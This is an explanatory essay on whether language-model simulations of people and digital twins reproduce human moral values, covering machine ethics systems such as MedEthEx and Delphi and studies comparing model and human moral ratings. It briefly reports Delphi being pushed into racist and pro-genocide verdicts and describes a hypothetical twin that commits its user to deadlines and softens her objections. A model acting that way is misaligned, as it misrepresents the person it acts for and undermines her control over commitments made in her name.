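# Can simulated people reproduce human moral values and social understanding?

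## What is a simulated person, and what would count as reproducing someone's morality?

A simulated person is a computational model built to answer or act as a particular person would. Researchers today usually start with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and give it material about the person, such as an interview, survey answers or a record of past choices. If the person is a real, named individual and the researchers check the model's answers against that individual's own, the model is called a digital twin. (Engineers and doctors also use the term for models of machines and hearts.) Researchers ask these models some questions about morality, including what the person values, how the person judges right and wrong, and which social rules the person recognises.

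Suppose Joan, a woman in her sixties, gives a two-hour interview to an automated voice interviewer, as more than a thousand American adults did for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). She tells her life story, including how she gave up a job rather than sign false delivery notes and later nursed her father through his last illness. A researcher then puts the transcript in a language model's prompt and asks how Joan would judge a doctor who, to spare a dying patient distress, tells her that her tests look fine. Joan has separately answered the same question, saying that the doctor did right.

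### How a language model comes to answer as Joan

A language model is a program that computes p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) given all the tokens so far. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that a model might rate "home" as likely and "bananas" as unlikely after "Can you come", but the reverse after "Can you eat". The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it has a whole answer. Because the pick is partly random, the same question can produce different answers. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers set by training on a vast body of text.

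Text in a model's input changes the probabilities of the words that follow. A persona prompt uses this effect by placing a description of a person in the input and instructing the model to answer as that person. Argyle and colleagues wrote persona prompts of a few first-person lines, such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican." Joan's prompt is thousands of words long. Putting her transcript before the question changes the probabilities of "justified" and "wrong." The model's weights don't change, so if the researcher deletes the transcript, nothing from it remains in the model.

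Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model's weights. A researcher who has interviewed a thousand people can train the model on their interviews and their answers to the doctor question, adjusting the weights in small steps so that the answers people gave become more probable. Joan's own answer has to stay out of this training. A held-out question is one whose answer by the modelled person is withheld from the model so that researchers can use it as a test. If Joan had said in the interview that doctors may lie to the dying, a correct answer would show only that the model can find a sentence in a transcript, so Park and colleagues removed survey questions that closely resembled the interviewer's. Joan's story about her father is fair evidence, because the model still has to infer her verdict from it.

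### Value, judgement, norm

"Joan's morality" covers at least three things, and they can pull in different directions.

A value is something a person treats as important across many situations. Joan values honesty, for example, and it may matter to her at work, in sport, in politics and among friends. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz set out the standard features of values in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, written for the European Social Survey (Schwartz, 2023; the date is that of the upload, and the text is about two decades older). Values are broader than attitudes, which concern a specific object or act. Values also carry feeling, so people who prize independence get upset when something threatens it. People rank their values too, and because almost any act involves several at once, what they do depends on how they trade them off.

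A moral judgement is a verdict that a particular act, person or policy is right, wrong, permissible or blameworthy. Joan's verdict is that the doctor did right. This is consistent with the delivery notes, though it looks odd beside them, because she puts mercy first at a deathbed. Schwartz sorts specific values into ten basic types and places both "honest" and "helpful" under benevolence, the concern for the welfare of people one is in frequent contact with. Two women with identical benevolence scores could therefore disagree completely about the doctor, and a model could get Joan's values right but her verdict wrong.

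A social norm is a shared rule about conduct that people follow partly because they believe others follow it and expect it. In Joan's town, nobody asks a bereaved family how the death came about. She would rather people asked, but she keeps quiet because her neighbours don't ask and would think her rude if she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's analysis, in which people prefer to conform to a norm on the condition that they expect others to conform (an empirical expectation) and expect others to think that one ought to conform (a normative expectation). Brushing one's teeth in the morning is common but isn't a social norm on this account, because people do it whether or not their neighbours do.

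Joan privately believes that people should ask. The encyclopedia calls this a personal normative belief, and it can differ sharply from what she thinks others believe. In a 1972 study, every landlord interviewed would have let a flat to an unmarried couple, yet they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Because people can misjudge the norms around them, a faithful model of Joan has to reproduce both her own opinion and her beliefs about her neighbours' opinions, including any mistakes in those beliefs.

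### Three claims

Saying that a model has reproduced Joan's morality could mean that it matches the average person, that it matches Joan, or that it has values of its own. These claims differ greatly in strength, and evidence for a weaker one does not support a stronger one.

*Matching the average person* means giving the answers that people give on average, or that people of Joan's age, sex and politics give. Suppose most people would condemn the doctor. The model, with Joan's transcript in its input, produces a condemnation, which matches the public's answer but not Joan's. The story of the delivery notes also suggests condemnation, so a hasty human reader might make the same mistake. Argyle and colleagues use the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how well a model mirrors the pattern of attitudes within groups of people, and they state explicitly that it does not imply an ability to simulate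 a specific individual.

*Matching a particular person* means giving the answers Joan gives, including the unusual ones. Those matter most, because where Joan thinks as everybody else does, a program with no information about her will do just as well as one with the whole transcript.

Even when a model matches a person's unusual answers, the person's reasons can remain in doubt. Schwartz gives the example of people who choose "protecting freedom of speech" in a survey as the most important goal for their country. Most presumably choose it because they are open-minded and tolerant, but an intolerant member of a fringe group might choose it because he fears the government. A model that treated him as tolerant would predict this answer correctly despite misunderstanding his values, and the mistake would show only on a later question that he and a tolerant person would answer differently. Showing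 that a model matches someone's values, and not just their answers to a particular questionnaire, therefore requires held-out questions from many areas of life.

*Having values of its own* means that the model is itself moved by the values it expresses. Suppose the model simulates Joan as well as anyone could ask. It produces her verdict on the doctor, gives her father's peaceful last weeks as the reason, and matches her answers to a hundred other held-out questions. The researcher then replaces her transcript with that of her brother, who never forgave the doctor. With the same weights, the model now produces a condemnation. Unlike Joan's own concern for mercy, any concern expressed in the earlier text disappeared when the transcript was replaced.

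The swap does not prove that the model has no values at all. An actor can play Joan in the afternoon and her brother in the evening and still have convictions, and a model might conceivably have settled dispositions underneath its roles, though they wouldn't be Joan's. People can also disagree about what being "moved" requires. If it takes only steady guidance of choices across many situations, a very good twin has part of what is needed for as long as the transcript stays in place. If it takes feeling, or treating a norm as a reason for one's own conduct (which is what it means here to internalise a norm), then matching answers cannot show whether the twin is moved. Researchers who write about these systems mostly don't claim that they feel or internalise norms. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin of someone's mind as a representation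 of the person and not the person, and locates its ethical importance in what others do because of its outputs.

### Why people want such models

Much of the interest in simulated people comes from researchers, because simulated respondents cost little and don't get tired. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) notes that proposals in marketing have mainly concerned the early stages of a study, such as trying out questions and running pilots. Argyle and colleagues similarly wanted to use simulated respondents to explore a hypothesis before paying human subjects to test it. Park and colleagues also want to estimate how people would react to a sudden shock before any data on it exist. For most of these purposes, simulated respondents only need to match the average of the right group.

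Advice and delegation require a match with a particular person, not just with an average, as two invented cases from Bonagiri and colleagues illustrate. Diego is a patient with depression and anxiety whose clinic builds a model of him from questionnaires, therapy transcripts and sleep data, then tries out treatments on the model first. The clinic might use it to predict whether involving his family would help him keep to his medication or break his trust. Maya leads a design team and has a simulated twin that drafts her replies and attends minor meetings for her. The twin commits her to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have made bluntly, behaving like a generic pleasant colleague instead of reproducing her judgement. Bonagiri and colleagues also warn about models that fill gaps in the data with information about "patients like Diego" and then pass for models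 of Diego, which presents a match with an average as a match with a person.

The family of an unconscious patient might want to ask a model what she would have chosen. This requires matching the particular person more than any other use does, and it is also the hardest to check, because nobody can ask her. The family can judge the model only by how well it did on questions she answered while she could. If Joan were the one dying, a model that matched only the average would have the doctor tell her everything. A model that correctly predicted her verdict on the doctor would not settle what she would want either, since she may forgive a lie told to someone else and still want the truth for herself.

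None of these uses obviously requires a model with values of its own.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were simulating populations on computers before language models existed. In 1959 an advertising man founded the Simulmatics Corporation in New York, and for John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign its researchers gathered election returns and opinion polls going back to 1952. According to an account on History News Network, they sorted voters into 480 types and political issues into 52 clusters, then used these to simulate the election. The New Republic's *The Anti-Democratic Origins of Voter Prediction* describes this "People Machine" as a program to profile voters and predict their behaviour. One of its types was working-class white Protestant women in northern cities. Each type represented the average of a group rather than an individual voter.

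Academic social simulation took a different route, which Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, trace to the economist Thomas Schelling's work on segregation in the early 1970s. In these models, each simulated agent follows a simple rule, such as moving house when too few neighbours belong to its own group, and the researcher observes the pattern that emerges when many agents do so at once. The method flourished in the 1990s and early 2000s but stalled after 2010. Critics complained that the agents merely followed if-then rules the modeller found plausible, with little room for beliefs, memories or the stories people tell, and that a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit nearly any data.

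Language models seemed to resolve the first complaint, because an agent that runs on one can at least produce talk about its reasons. Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, to create what they named "silicon samples". For each real participant in several large American surveys, they wrote a short backstory from the participant's demographic details and had the model complete the same tasks. Without these survey backstories, the probability the model gives to a vote V is the sum, over all backstories B, of P(V | B) × P(B), where P(B) reflects who writes on the internet. Argyle and colleagues replaced that P(B) with the mix of backstories in a nationally representative survey and kept the model's P(V | B). If the model is wrong about how people with a given background vote, even a perfect sample of backgrounds will not correct the error.

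A silicon sample contains one simulated subject per human participant, but these subjects are not digital twins. Two participants with the same demographic details get the same backstory, and therefore the same probabilities, even if they disagree about doctors who lie.

A year later, *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) populated a small virtual town with 25 simulated people. Each started from a one-paragraph description and had a running record of experiences, which the program could use to retrieve memories, draw conclusions and make plans. When the designers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, other characters passed on the invitations and some came. In a footnote, the designers compare their characters to animated Disney figures, which can be believable without genuine agency. Believability was the natural standard because the characters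 were invented, so there were no real people to compare them with.

A model of a named individual uses a real person's own account of herself, such as an interview with Joan, instead of an invented character sketch. Joan can answer the same questionnaire given to the model, so a researcher can find out where the model is wrong about her.

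## What did machine ethics try to build, and what did it learn?

A researcher can check a model of Joan against her own answers. The people who first tried to give computers a moral sense had no such answers to check against. Their field, machine ethics, set out to build artificial moral agents, machines with some capacity for moral reasoning or ethical decision-making. For Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, the ultimate goal was "to create autonomous ethical machines". An ethical machine in this sense gets moral questions right, whether or not it resembles any particular person.

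*How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) collects the reasons people have given for wanting ethical robots. Driverless cars and care robots will face situations where people can get hurt, so they may need ethics of their own. An ethical robot would also refuse to help a burglar. Some enthusiasts expected machines to behave better than people, while others mainly hoped to learn about morality, because programming it requires spelling out details that philosophers can leave vague. The ethicists Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins found none of these reasons convincing. For instance, a heart monitor works in a morally charged setting but only has to report its readings to a doctor. The public also seems wary. In a large 2018 study, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people disliked machines making medical, legal and military decisions even when the results were good.

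### Four kinds of ethical agent

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor divided machines into four kinds by their relation to ethics. Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether this division can still help regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

An *ethical-impact agent* is any machine whose use has moral consequences. Moor's example was the robot jockey that replaced small boys, some of them slaves, in Qatari camel racing. The robot spared children from slavery, though nothing in it represents slavery. An *implicit ethical agent* behaves well because its designers built good behaviour into it. A cash machine pays out the right sum and an autopilot keeps the plane level, though neither represents honesty or safety.

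An *explicit ethical agent* does contain such a representation and uses it to calculate what to do. The Andersons' medical programs are the standard example. A *full ethical agent* makes moral judgements, can justify them, and has the consciousness, intentions and free will that people normally attribute to a responsible adult. Ordinary adults are full ethical agents, but philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever be one.

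Most work in machine ethics has gone into explicit agents. A designer can start from principles and apply them to cases, or start from many judged cases and let a program find the pattern in them.

### Starting from duties

The best-known top-down rules are Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Stenseke points out that a machine can't avoid harm until it can recognise which acts and outcomes count as harm. Rules can also conflict. The doctor in Joan's example has a duty to tell the truth and a duty to spare a dying woman distress, and a list of duties alone doesn't determine which one takes priority.

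The Andersons worked with the computer scientist Chris Armen on this problem of conflicting duties, and built a program called MedEthEx. They borrowed the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of prima facie duties, each of which binds unless a weightier one overrides it. From medical ethics they took the duties to avoid harm, to do good and to respect a patient's autonomy. They restricted the program to one kind of dilemma, in which a patient has refused a treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

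Each option gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because he has an irrational fear of medicines. His case might look like this:

| Duty | Try again | Accept refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Do good | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |

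Accepting his refusal scores only +1 for autonomy because he decided partly out of fear. If he had refused the same antibiotic out of a lifelong religious conviction, while thinking clearly and fully informed, accepting would score +2 and the difference would be −3.

Adding up the last column would favour trying again in both cases. The Andersons wanted the trade-off to come from ethicists, so they gave the program cases on which ethicists agree, each with its scores and the accepted answer. A learning method called inductive logic programming then searched for a rule. It starts from the most general rule, "always try again", and adds conditions on the differences until the rule no longer covers any case in which the ethicists would accept the refusal. If the narrowed rule misses cases in which they would try again, the method adds another clause to cover them.

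The resulting principle was that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would violate the duty to avoid harm to any degree or severely violate the duty to do good. These conditions hold for the frightened patient but not for the religious one. The principle was implicit in the verdicts, but the Andersons knew of no ethicist who had stated it before.

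They reused the approach in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours that harm takes to develop. As the hours pass, the scores change, and the system moves from accepting the patient's refusal to reminding the patient again or notifying the doctor.

Anyone can read the Andersons' principle and point to the clause they think is wrong, which is an advantage. But a person still has to make many of the moral judgments when scoring a case, such as deciding that a fear of medicines makes a choice less autonomous and that a religious conviction doesn't. Two reasonable nurses might score the same case differently. The method also relies on cases where experts agree, so it has little to learn from where they disagree.

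### Starting from cases

The largest attempt to work upwards from cases is a program called Delphi. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a first step towards everyday moral sense in machines. Given "helping a friend", Delphi returns "it's good", but given "helping a friend spread fake news", it returns "it's bad". Its designers followed the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to put many moral cases to many people and look for patterns in their verdicts. Rawls never tried this, since nobody in 1951 could have handled the data.

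*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, gives two reasons for preferring cases to rules. The first is that rules conflict in everyday situations, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. The second is that researchers put more of their own morality into the machine when they choose its rules than when they collect other people's verdicts.

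Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.67 million items they assembled from existing datasets. Most of the items come from Social Chemistry, which contains 104,000 situations from sources including the advice column Dear Abby and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Crowdworkers wrote roughly 292,000 rules of thumb for these situations, such as that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning.

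A program used templates to turn those 292,000 rules into roughly 1.45 million items. It rephrased a judged act as a question, attached the situation it came from, or reversed the verdict so that Delphi could learn to reject it ("it is rude to protect the feelings of others"). The Norm Bank therefore contains far fewer separate human verdicts than its size suggests. ETHICS, one of the smaller datasets, deliberately leaves out divisive subjects such as mercy killing, and the case of Joan's doctor is close to these.

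Jiang and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning. They started with a version of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion weights, that already had extra training on commonsense questions about physical and social life. They then trained it on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours. For each situation, the finished model produces a label (positive, negative, or discretionary, meaning up to the individual) and a short written verdict.

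Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was 92.8% accurate. They sampled its written verdicts on situations from outside its training data, and three crowdworkers voted on whether each verdict was plausible. Delphi scored 91.2% on open descriptions and 94.3% on yes-or-no statements, and the overall figure matches the average of the two. Plausibility is a lenient standard for moral verdicts, because "it's rude" and "it's okay" can both be plausible verdicts on ignoring a friend's call. When Delphi had to choose one of three labels, it matched the original data 80.4% of the time. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 40.6%.

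GPT-3 reached 82.8% on plausibility and 49.9% on the three labels when given 30 solved examples. In the 2025 version, Jiang and colleagues also report 79.5% accuracy for GPT-4 without examples. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the comparison doesn't show how Delphi would fare against current models.

Delphi's handling of context is more impressive. It returns "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing one to save a child, and "it's wrong" again for killing one to please a child. To test this, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by adding details to simple ones. Mowing the lawn late at night, for example, stops being a problem if you live in the middle of nowhere. Delphi got 88.7% of these right, against 72.6% for GPT-3 when given 30 examples. Whenever an added detail moved human verdicts up or down, Delphi's moved in the same direction, though agreement fell to 74.5% when the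 size of the shift also counted.

### What went wrong in public

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021, and people sent it more than four million queries. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors found it fairly easy to get racist, sexist or pro-genocide verdicts from it. Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi labeled becoming a robot "bad" and becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards users had to accept a set of conditions before asking anything.

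Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for bias more systematically by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people. This gave 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to agree with 1.3% of them. The failures were concentrated in statements about poor and homeless people and about people from places such as North Korea. The failure rate was 6.07% for descriptions of social and economic status. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced the overall rate to 0.2%. Some of the failures therefore probably reflect ambiguous wording, because "have the right" can be read as a claim about the rights people have in practice, which may be fewer than everyone agrees they should have.

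Delphi's judgments were also culturally narrow. It answered "it is normal" for eating with the left hand in India, where many people find this offensive. It also had trouble with legal questions. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports the view of Delphi's designers that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. The correct answer is less obvious when the driver runs the light in an emergency.

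### The case against Delphi, and the reply

The most thorough critics thought that fixing such errors would not make the models safe. Their critique first appeared as *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), within weeks of the launch. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) expanded it in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* and called such models "unsafe at any accuracy".

The training data pair each situation *s* with a judgement *j*, and training makes the recorded judgements as probable as possible by minimising −Σ log p(*j* | *s*). Talat and colleagues argue that a model that did this perfectly would reproduce the results of polling the same crowdworkers at the same time. The average of a crowd's guesses at an ox's weight may come close to the truth, because the ox has a weight, but they deny that a moral question has an answer of that sort for the average to approach.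 In some parts of Europe most people hold prejudices against Roma, and a model trained on their verdicts could reproduce the prejudice as moral judgement.

They also ask whose verdicts these are. Where the datasets record who the crowdworkers were, most were white and American, and much of the text came from Reddit. Some verdicts weren't moral ones. Delphi returned "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, and "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee while pregnant and for drinking it as a Mormon, which fails to distinguish medical advice from religious law.

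Talat and colleagues are most troubled that Delphi gives verdicts without reasons. People change their moral views by arguing, and the abolition of slavery needed people who rejected what others accepted. Delphi offers no argument to dispute. Nobody can be held responsible for its verdicts either, since the crowdworkers never saw the new question and a program can't take responsibility. They call this "populism without democracy". They would rather engineers made AI safe the way seat belts make cars safe, without building moral reasoning into it.

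Jiang and colleagues answer that Delphi is descriptive, meaning that it predicts people's judgements rather than prescribing what is right, and that they don't necessarily endorse the verdicts in the Norm Bank. The 2025 version is also worded more carefully. The preprint's abstract described "teaching machines moral sense", while the journal abstract describes a system trained to predict the judgements of US participants. They add that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions and that most of these participants were educated and white, which more or less concedes the point about whose norms Delphi reflects.

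The defence that Delphi only describes moral judgments doesn't fully work, because its own designers also used its predictions as a standard for what ought to be written. In one experiment, a second model wrote stories a sentence at a time, proposing five continuations at each step, and the designers used Delphi's scores to choose which one to keep. Whether "it's wrong" is a prediction or a ruling depends on how people use it, and a public website that answers any moral question encourages them to treat it as a ruling.

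Jiang and colleagues largely agree with their critics about averaging. Rawls himself later argued that ethics has to "work from both ends", with principles of justice correcting common opinion. The researchers built two systems based on this idea. For Delphi+, they took 78,131 queries from the public website, many about race, gender and other identities, had crowdworkers correct Delphi's answers, and retrained it. The failure rate on the human rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%.

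Their other system, DelphiHYBRID, brings back explicit rules. Given "mass genocide for the greater good", it splits the phrase into parts and collects Delphi's verdict on each, which is positive for achieving a greater good and negative for mass genocide. It adds verdicts from ten rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", marks which verdicts contradict each other, and searches for the answer that leaves the fewest contradictions. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on trick questions and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. A reader can now see which rule or sub-verdict produced the result and dispute it, but there is still no one who has to respond to the objection.

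### The moral Turing test

If people don't agree on the right answers, it's hard to say when a moral machine has succeeded. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered adapting Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, so that nobody would first have to decide which moral theory is true. A questioner discusses morality with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the questioner does no better than chance at telling them apart.

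Allen, Varner and Zinser had doubts about their own test because it rewards talk, and a machine might talk well about morality but act badly. Judges could instead compare descriptions of what the person and the machine did, but they might then recognize the machine because it behaved better than people do. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore considered asking judges which of the two is less moral, with the machine passing if judges don't pick it more often than they pick the human. This standard is still low, because people do a good deal of wrong, and a machine that did no worse could still do things nobody would want a machine to do.

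Language models eventually made such tests easy to run, and *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) summarises several. In 2024 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave 299 American adults pairs of short passages explaining why some act was or wasn't wrong, one by a person and one by GPT-4. The participants first rated the passages without knowing where they came from, and found GPT-4's more rational, trustworthy and intelligent. The researchers then told them that a computer had written one of each pair and asked them to say which. They were right more often than chance, apparently because GPT-4's passages showed less emotion. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test, possibly because its passages seemed too good.

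Later studies support the same conclusion. Basile Garcia and colleagues found that participants often preferred GPT-3.5's justifications in emotionally charged cases. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Readers rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct, though they could still tell the model's answers from human ones.

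Judges can prefer a machine's justification to a person's and still be able to tell which is which. The qualities they prefer can even help them identify the machine. Suppose judges prefer the machine's passage in 70 of 100 pairs because it is calm and well organised. Once they know that one passage in each pair comes from a machine, they might use those qualities to identify it in 90 pairs. The machine would pass only if they identified it in about 50, the number expected from guessing. Preference also depends on how a passage reads, and a persuasive passage can defend a bad verdict. A reader who sees one justification cannot tell whether the model would reverse its verdict if the question were put differently. Garcia and colleagues found that models' moral judgements shifted more than people's when the framing of a scenario changed.

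### When the target became one person

Delphi estimates p(*j* | *s*), the probability of a judgement given a situation, and nothing in its input identifies a particular judge. A model of Joan has to estimate p(*j* | *s*, *i*), where *i* is the person judging. The two are related by an average over everyone in the population:

p(*j* | *s*) = Σ p(*i*) × p(*j* | *s*, *i*)

Suppose 70 people in 100 condemn the doctor who lied to his dying patient. A perfect Delphi would give condemnation a probability of 0.7, so that would be its most probable verdict no matter who asked. No survey can settle whether that verdict is morally correct. But if the aim is to model Joan, who doesn't condemn the doctor, the verdict is wrong, and a researcher can show this by looking up what she said.

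The objections to Delphi apply differently to a model of one person. A model of Joan should have her norms, even if they are American or old-fashioned. Contradictory verdicts in the data are not a defect, because Joan and her brother disagree about the doctor and good models of them should too. Strangers' preferences are no longer good evidence of a model's quality, because strangers may prefer a model that misrepresents Joan by defending her verdict more eloquently than she ever would.

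The new standard also gives up one goal of machine ethics, reducing prejudice in a model's judgments. If Joan is prejudiced against homeless people, a faithful model of her has to reproduce that prejudice, and the kind of retraining that improved Delphi+ would make the model less accurate.

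## How closely do language models match people's moral judgements on average?

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's moral ratings correlated with average human ratings at r = 0.95. They gave the model 16 scenarios as examples, then had it rate 464 others from −4 (very immoral) to +4 (very moral). The scenarios came from five published papers and included yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, outperformed Delphi, which had been trained two years earlier on more than a million moral verdicts.

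The researchers had doubted that language models could capture human judgement, and they checked that GPT-3.5 hadn't memorised the scenarios. They still called the result "just one anecdote". One explanation they offered is that moral judgements depend heavily on a few features, such as an intentional act, damage and a vulnerable victim, which a language model may detect easily. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions compete. For example, it didn't condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, as people did, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

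Dillion and colleagues expected models to supplement human participants, not fully replace them. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) replied in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that moral psychology can't do without human subjects. According to Schröder and colleagues, one argument in that paper is that researchers can't trust simulated answers without checking them against people's, and once they have people's answers, they no longer need the simulated ones.

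### What a correlation of 0.95 leaves out

If hᵢ is the average human rating of scenario i, mᵢ is the model's rating, and h̄ and m̄ are the averages over all scenarios, then

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

The correlation equals 1 whenever mᵢ = a + b × hᵢ, for any a and any positive b. A model that doubled every human rating would therefore correlate perfectly with people, even if it rated small offences as serious ones.

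Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes research led by Matthew Grizzard that compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with those of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

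High correlations are also easy to get when the scenarios' average ratings form two separate clusters. Schröder and colleagues collected new human ratings for 30 of the scenarios that Dillion and colleagues had used. Every average lay either between −3.5 and −1.9 or between 2.4 and 3.4. A program that gave every good act the same high score and every bad act the same low score would correlate with these averages at 0.99, as strongly as the best language models did.

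### Changing a word

Schröder and colleagues then changed the wording of the 30 scenarios. They suspected that language models, which learn from text, respond alike to sentences that look alike even when the meanings differ. In one scenario, Person X "worked on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners". They changed "wrongfully" to "rightfully". People's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.86 to 3.81.

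The final sample was 374 American adults, who each rated either the original or the reworded set. Four models rated both sets ten times. One was Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama-3.1 70B that other researchers had fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Both people and models were told in the instructions that odd wording was not a mistake.

| Rater | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items | Average shift after rewording |
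|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Part of the fall in correlation occurs because rewording the items moved many human averages towards the middle of the scale and broke up the two clusters. The shifts in the last column don't have this problem, so they are the most informative comparison. People's ratings moved about five times as far as GPT-4o-mini's and about twice as far as Llama's and Centaur's. Centaur's training on psychology experiments made almost no difference.

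Some of the reworded items are very strange, though. In one, Person X rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, an elderly mosquito fails to catch a lift. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, argue that people are unlikely to give stable or meaningful moral judgements of such sentences, so a model's failure to match those judgements is hard to interpret. People did disagree more about the new versions, and their ratings were more spread out in 28 of the 30 pairs. Nearly 200 people rated each version, so the averages are still fairly precise, but it isn't obvious what they measure for items this strange.

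Dillion and colleagues wrote 72 new scenarios, varying the help or harm done, the victim's vulnerability and the intentions of the person acting. They asked 727 Americans how moral each act was and how confusing they found the description. The models' judgements were closer to people's on the scenarios people found clear, and the models could also estimate which ones people would find confusing. Three of the researchers, Dillion, Tandon and Kurt Gray, also wrote the 2023 paper, so they are partly defending their own earlier result.

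Confusion can't explain everything in the original test, because some of the reworded scenarios were clear. One was about releasing rightfully convicted prisoners. Another was about setting traps for rats instead of stray cats, a change that raised people's rating from −2.78 to 1.24 but GPT-4o-mini's only from −3.96 to −1.59. I take the rewording test to show that these four models could match people closely on familiar scenarios without following changes in meaning as people do.

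The study does not show that newer models would make the same mistakes, since none of the four it tested was a leading model even when it came out in 2025.

### Where people disagree

In the previous section's example, 70 people in 100 condemned the doctor who lied to his dying patient and 30 did not, a split that an average rating hides. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models reproduce such splits. It used posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, which had also been a source for Delphi.

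They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. Since models train heavily on Reddit, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in neutral language, then asked it three times whether the retelling came from that forum. They kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never recognised. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, or about 32 per dilemma. If a dilemma had 32 verdicts, they put it to each model 32 times and measured

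Δ = |share of people answering "acceptable" − share of model answers that were "acceptable"|

OpenAI's models did best, with an average gap (Δ) of about 0.25. Pooling answers from all ten models reduced the gap to 0.22. Agreement was good when at least nine in ten commenters gave the same verdict, and it worsened steadily as commenters became more divided. When commenters were split almost evenly, the gap for OpenAI's models was about 0.34. In these cases, the models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

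Some of this decline follows from arithmetic. A model that always gives the majority verdict is off by 5 points when 95% of people agree, but by 50 points when they split evenly. The gap could therefore widen just because models give the same answer too often, even if they understand hard dilemmas as well as easy ones.

Other evidence suggests that models also miss the majority view when cases are ambiguous. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 scenarios about acts such as mercy killing, theft and lying to support someone, and asked 101 people to choose between blame, support and neutrality. Three open models, prompted directly, matched the most common human answer about 30% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. This is much less agreement than a correlation of 0.95 would suggest, but two of the models were small, with 7 and 8 billion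 weights, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found both problems in a medical setting. In the first experiment, people and models chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, knowing each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Across 14 such choices, people went against the majority 17.31% of the time, compared with 0.24% (Llama-3.3-70B) to 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) for the eight models in the comparison.

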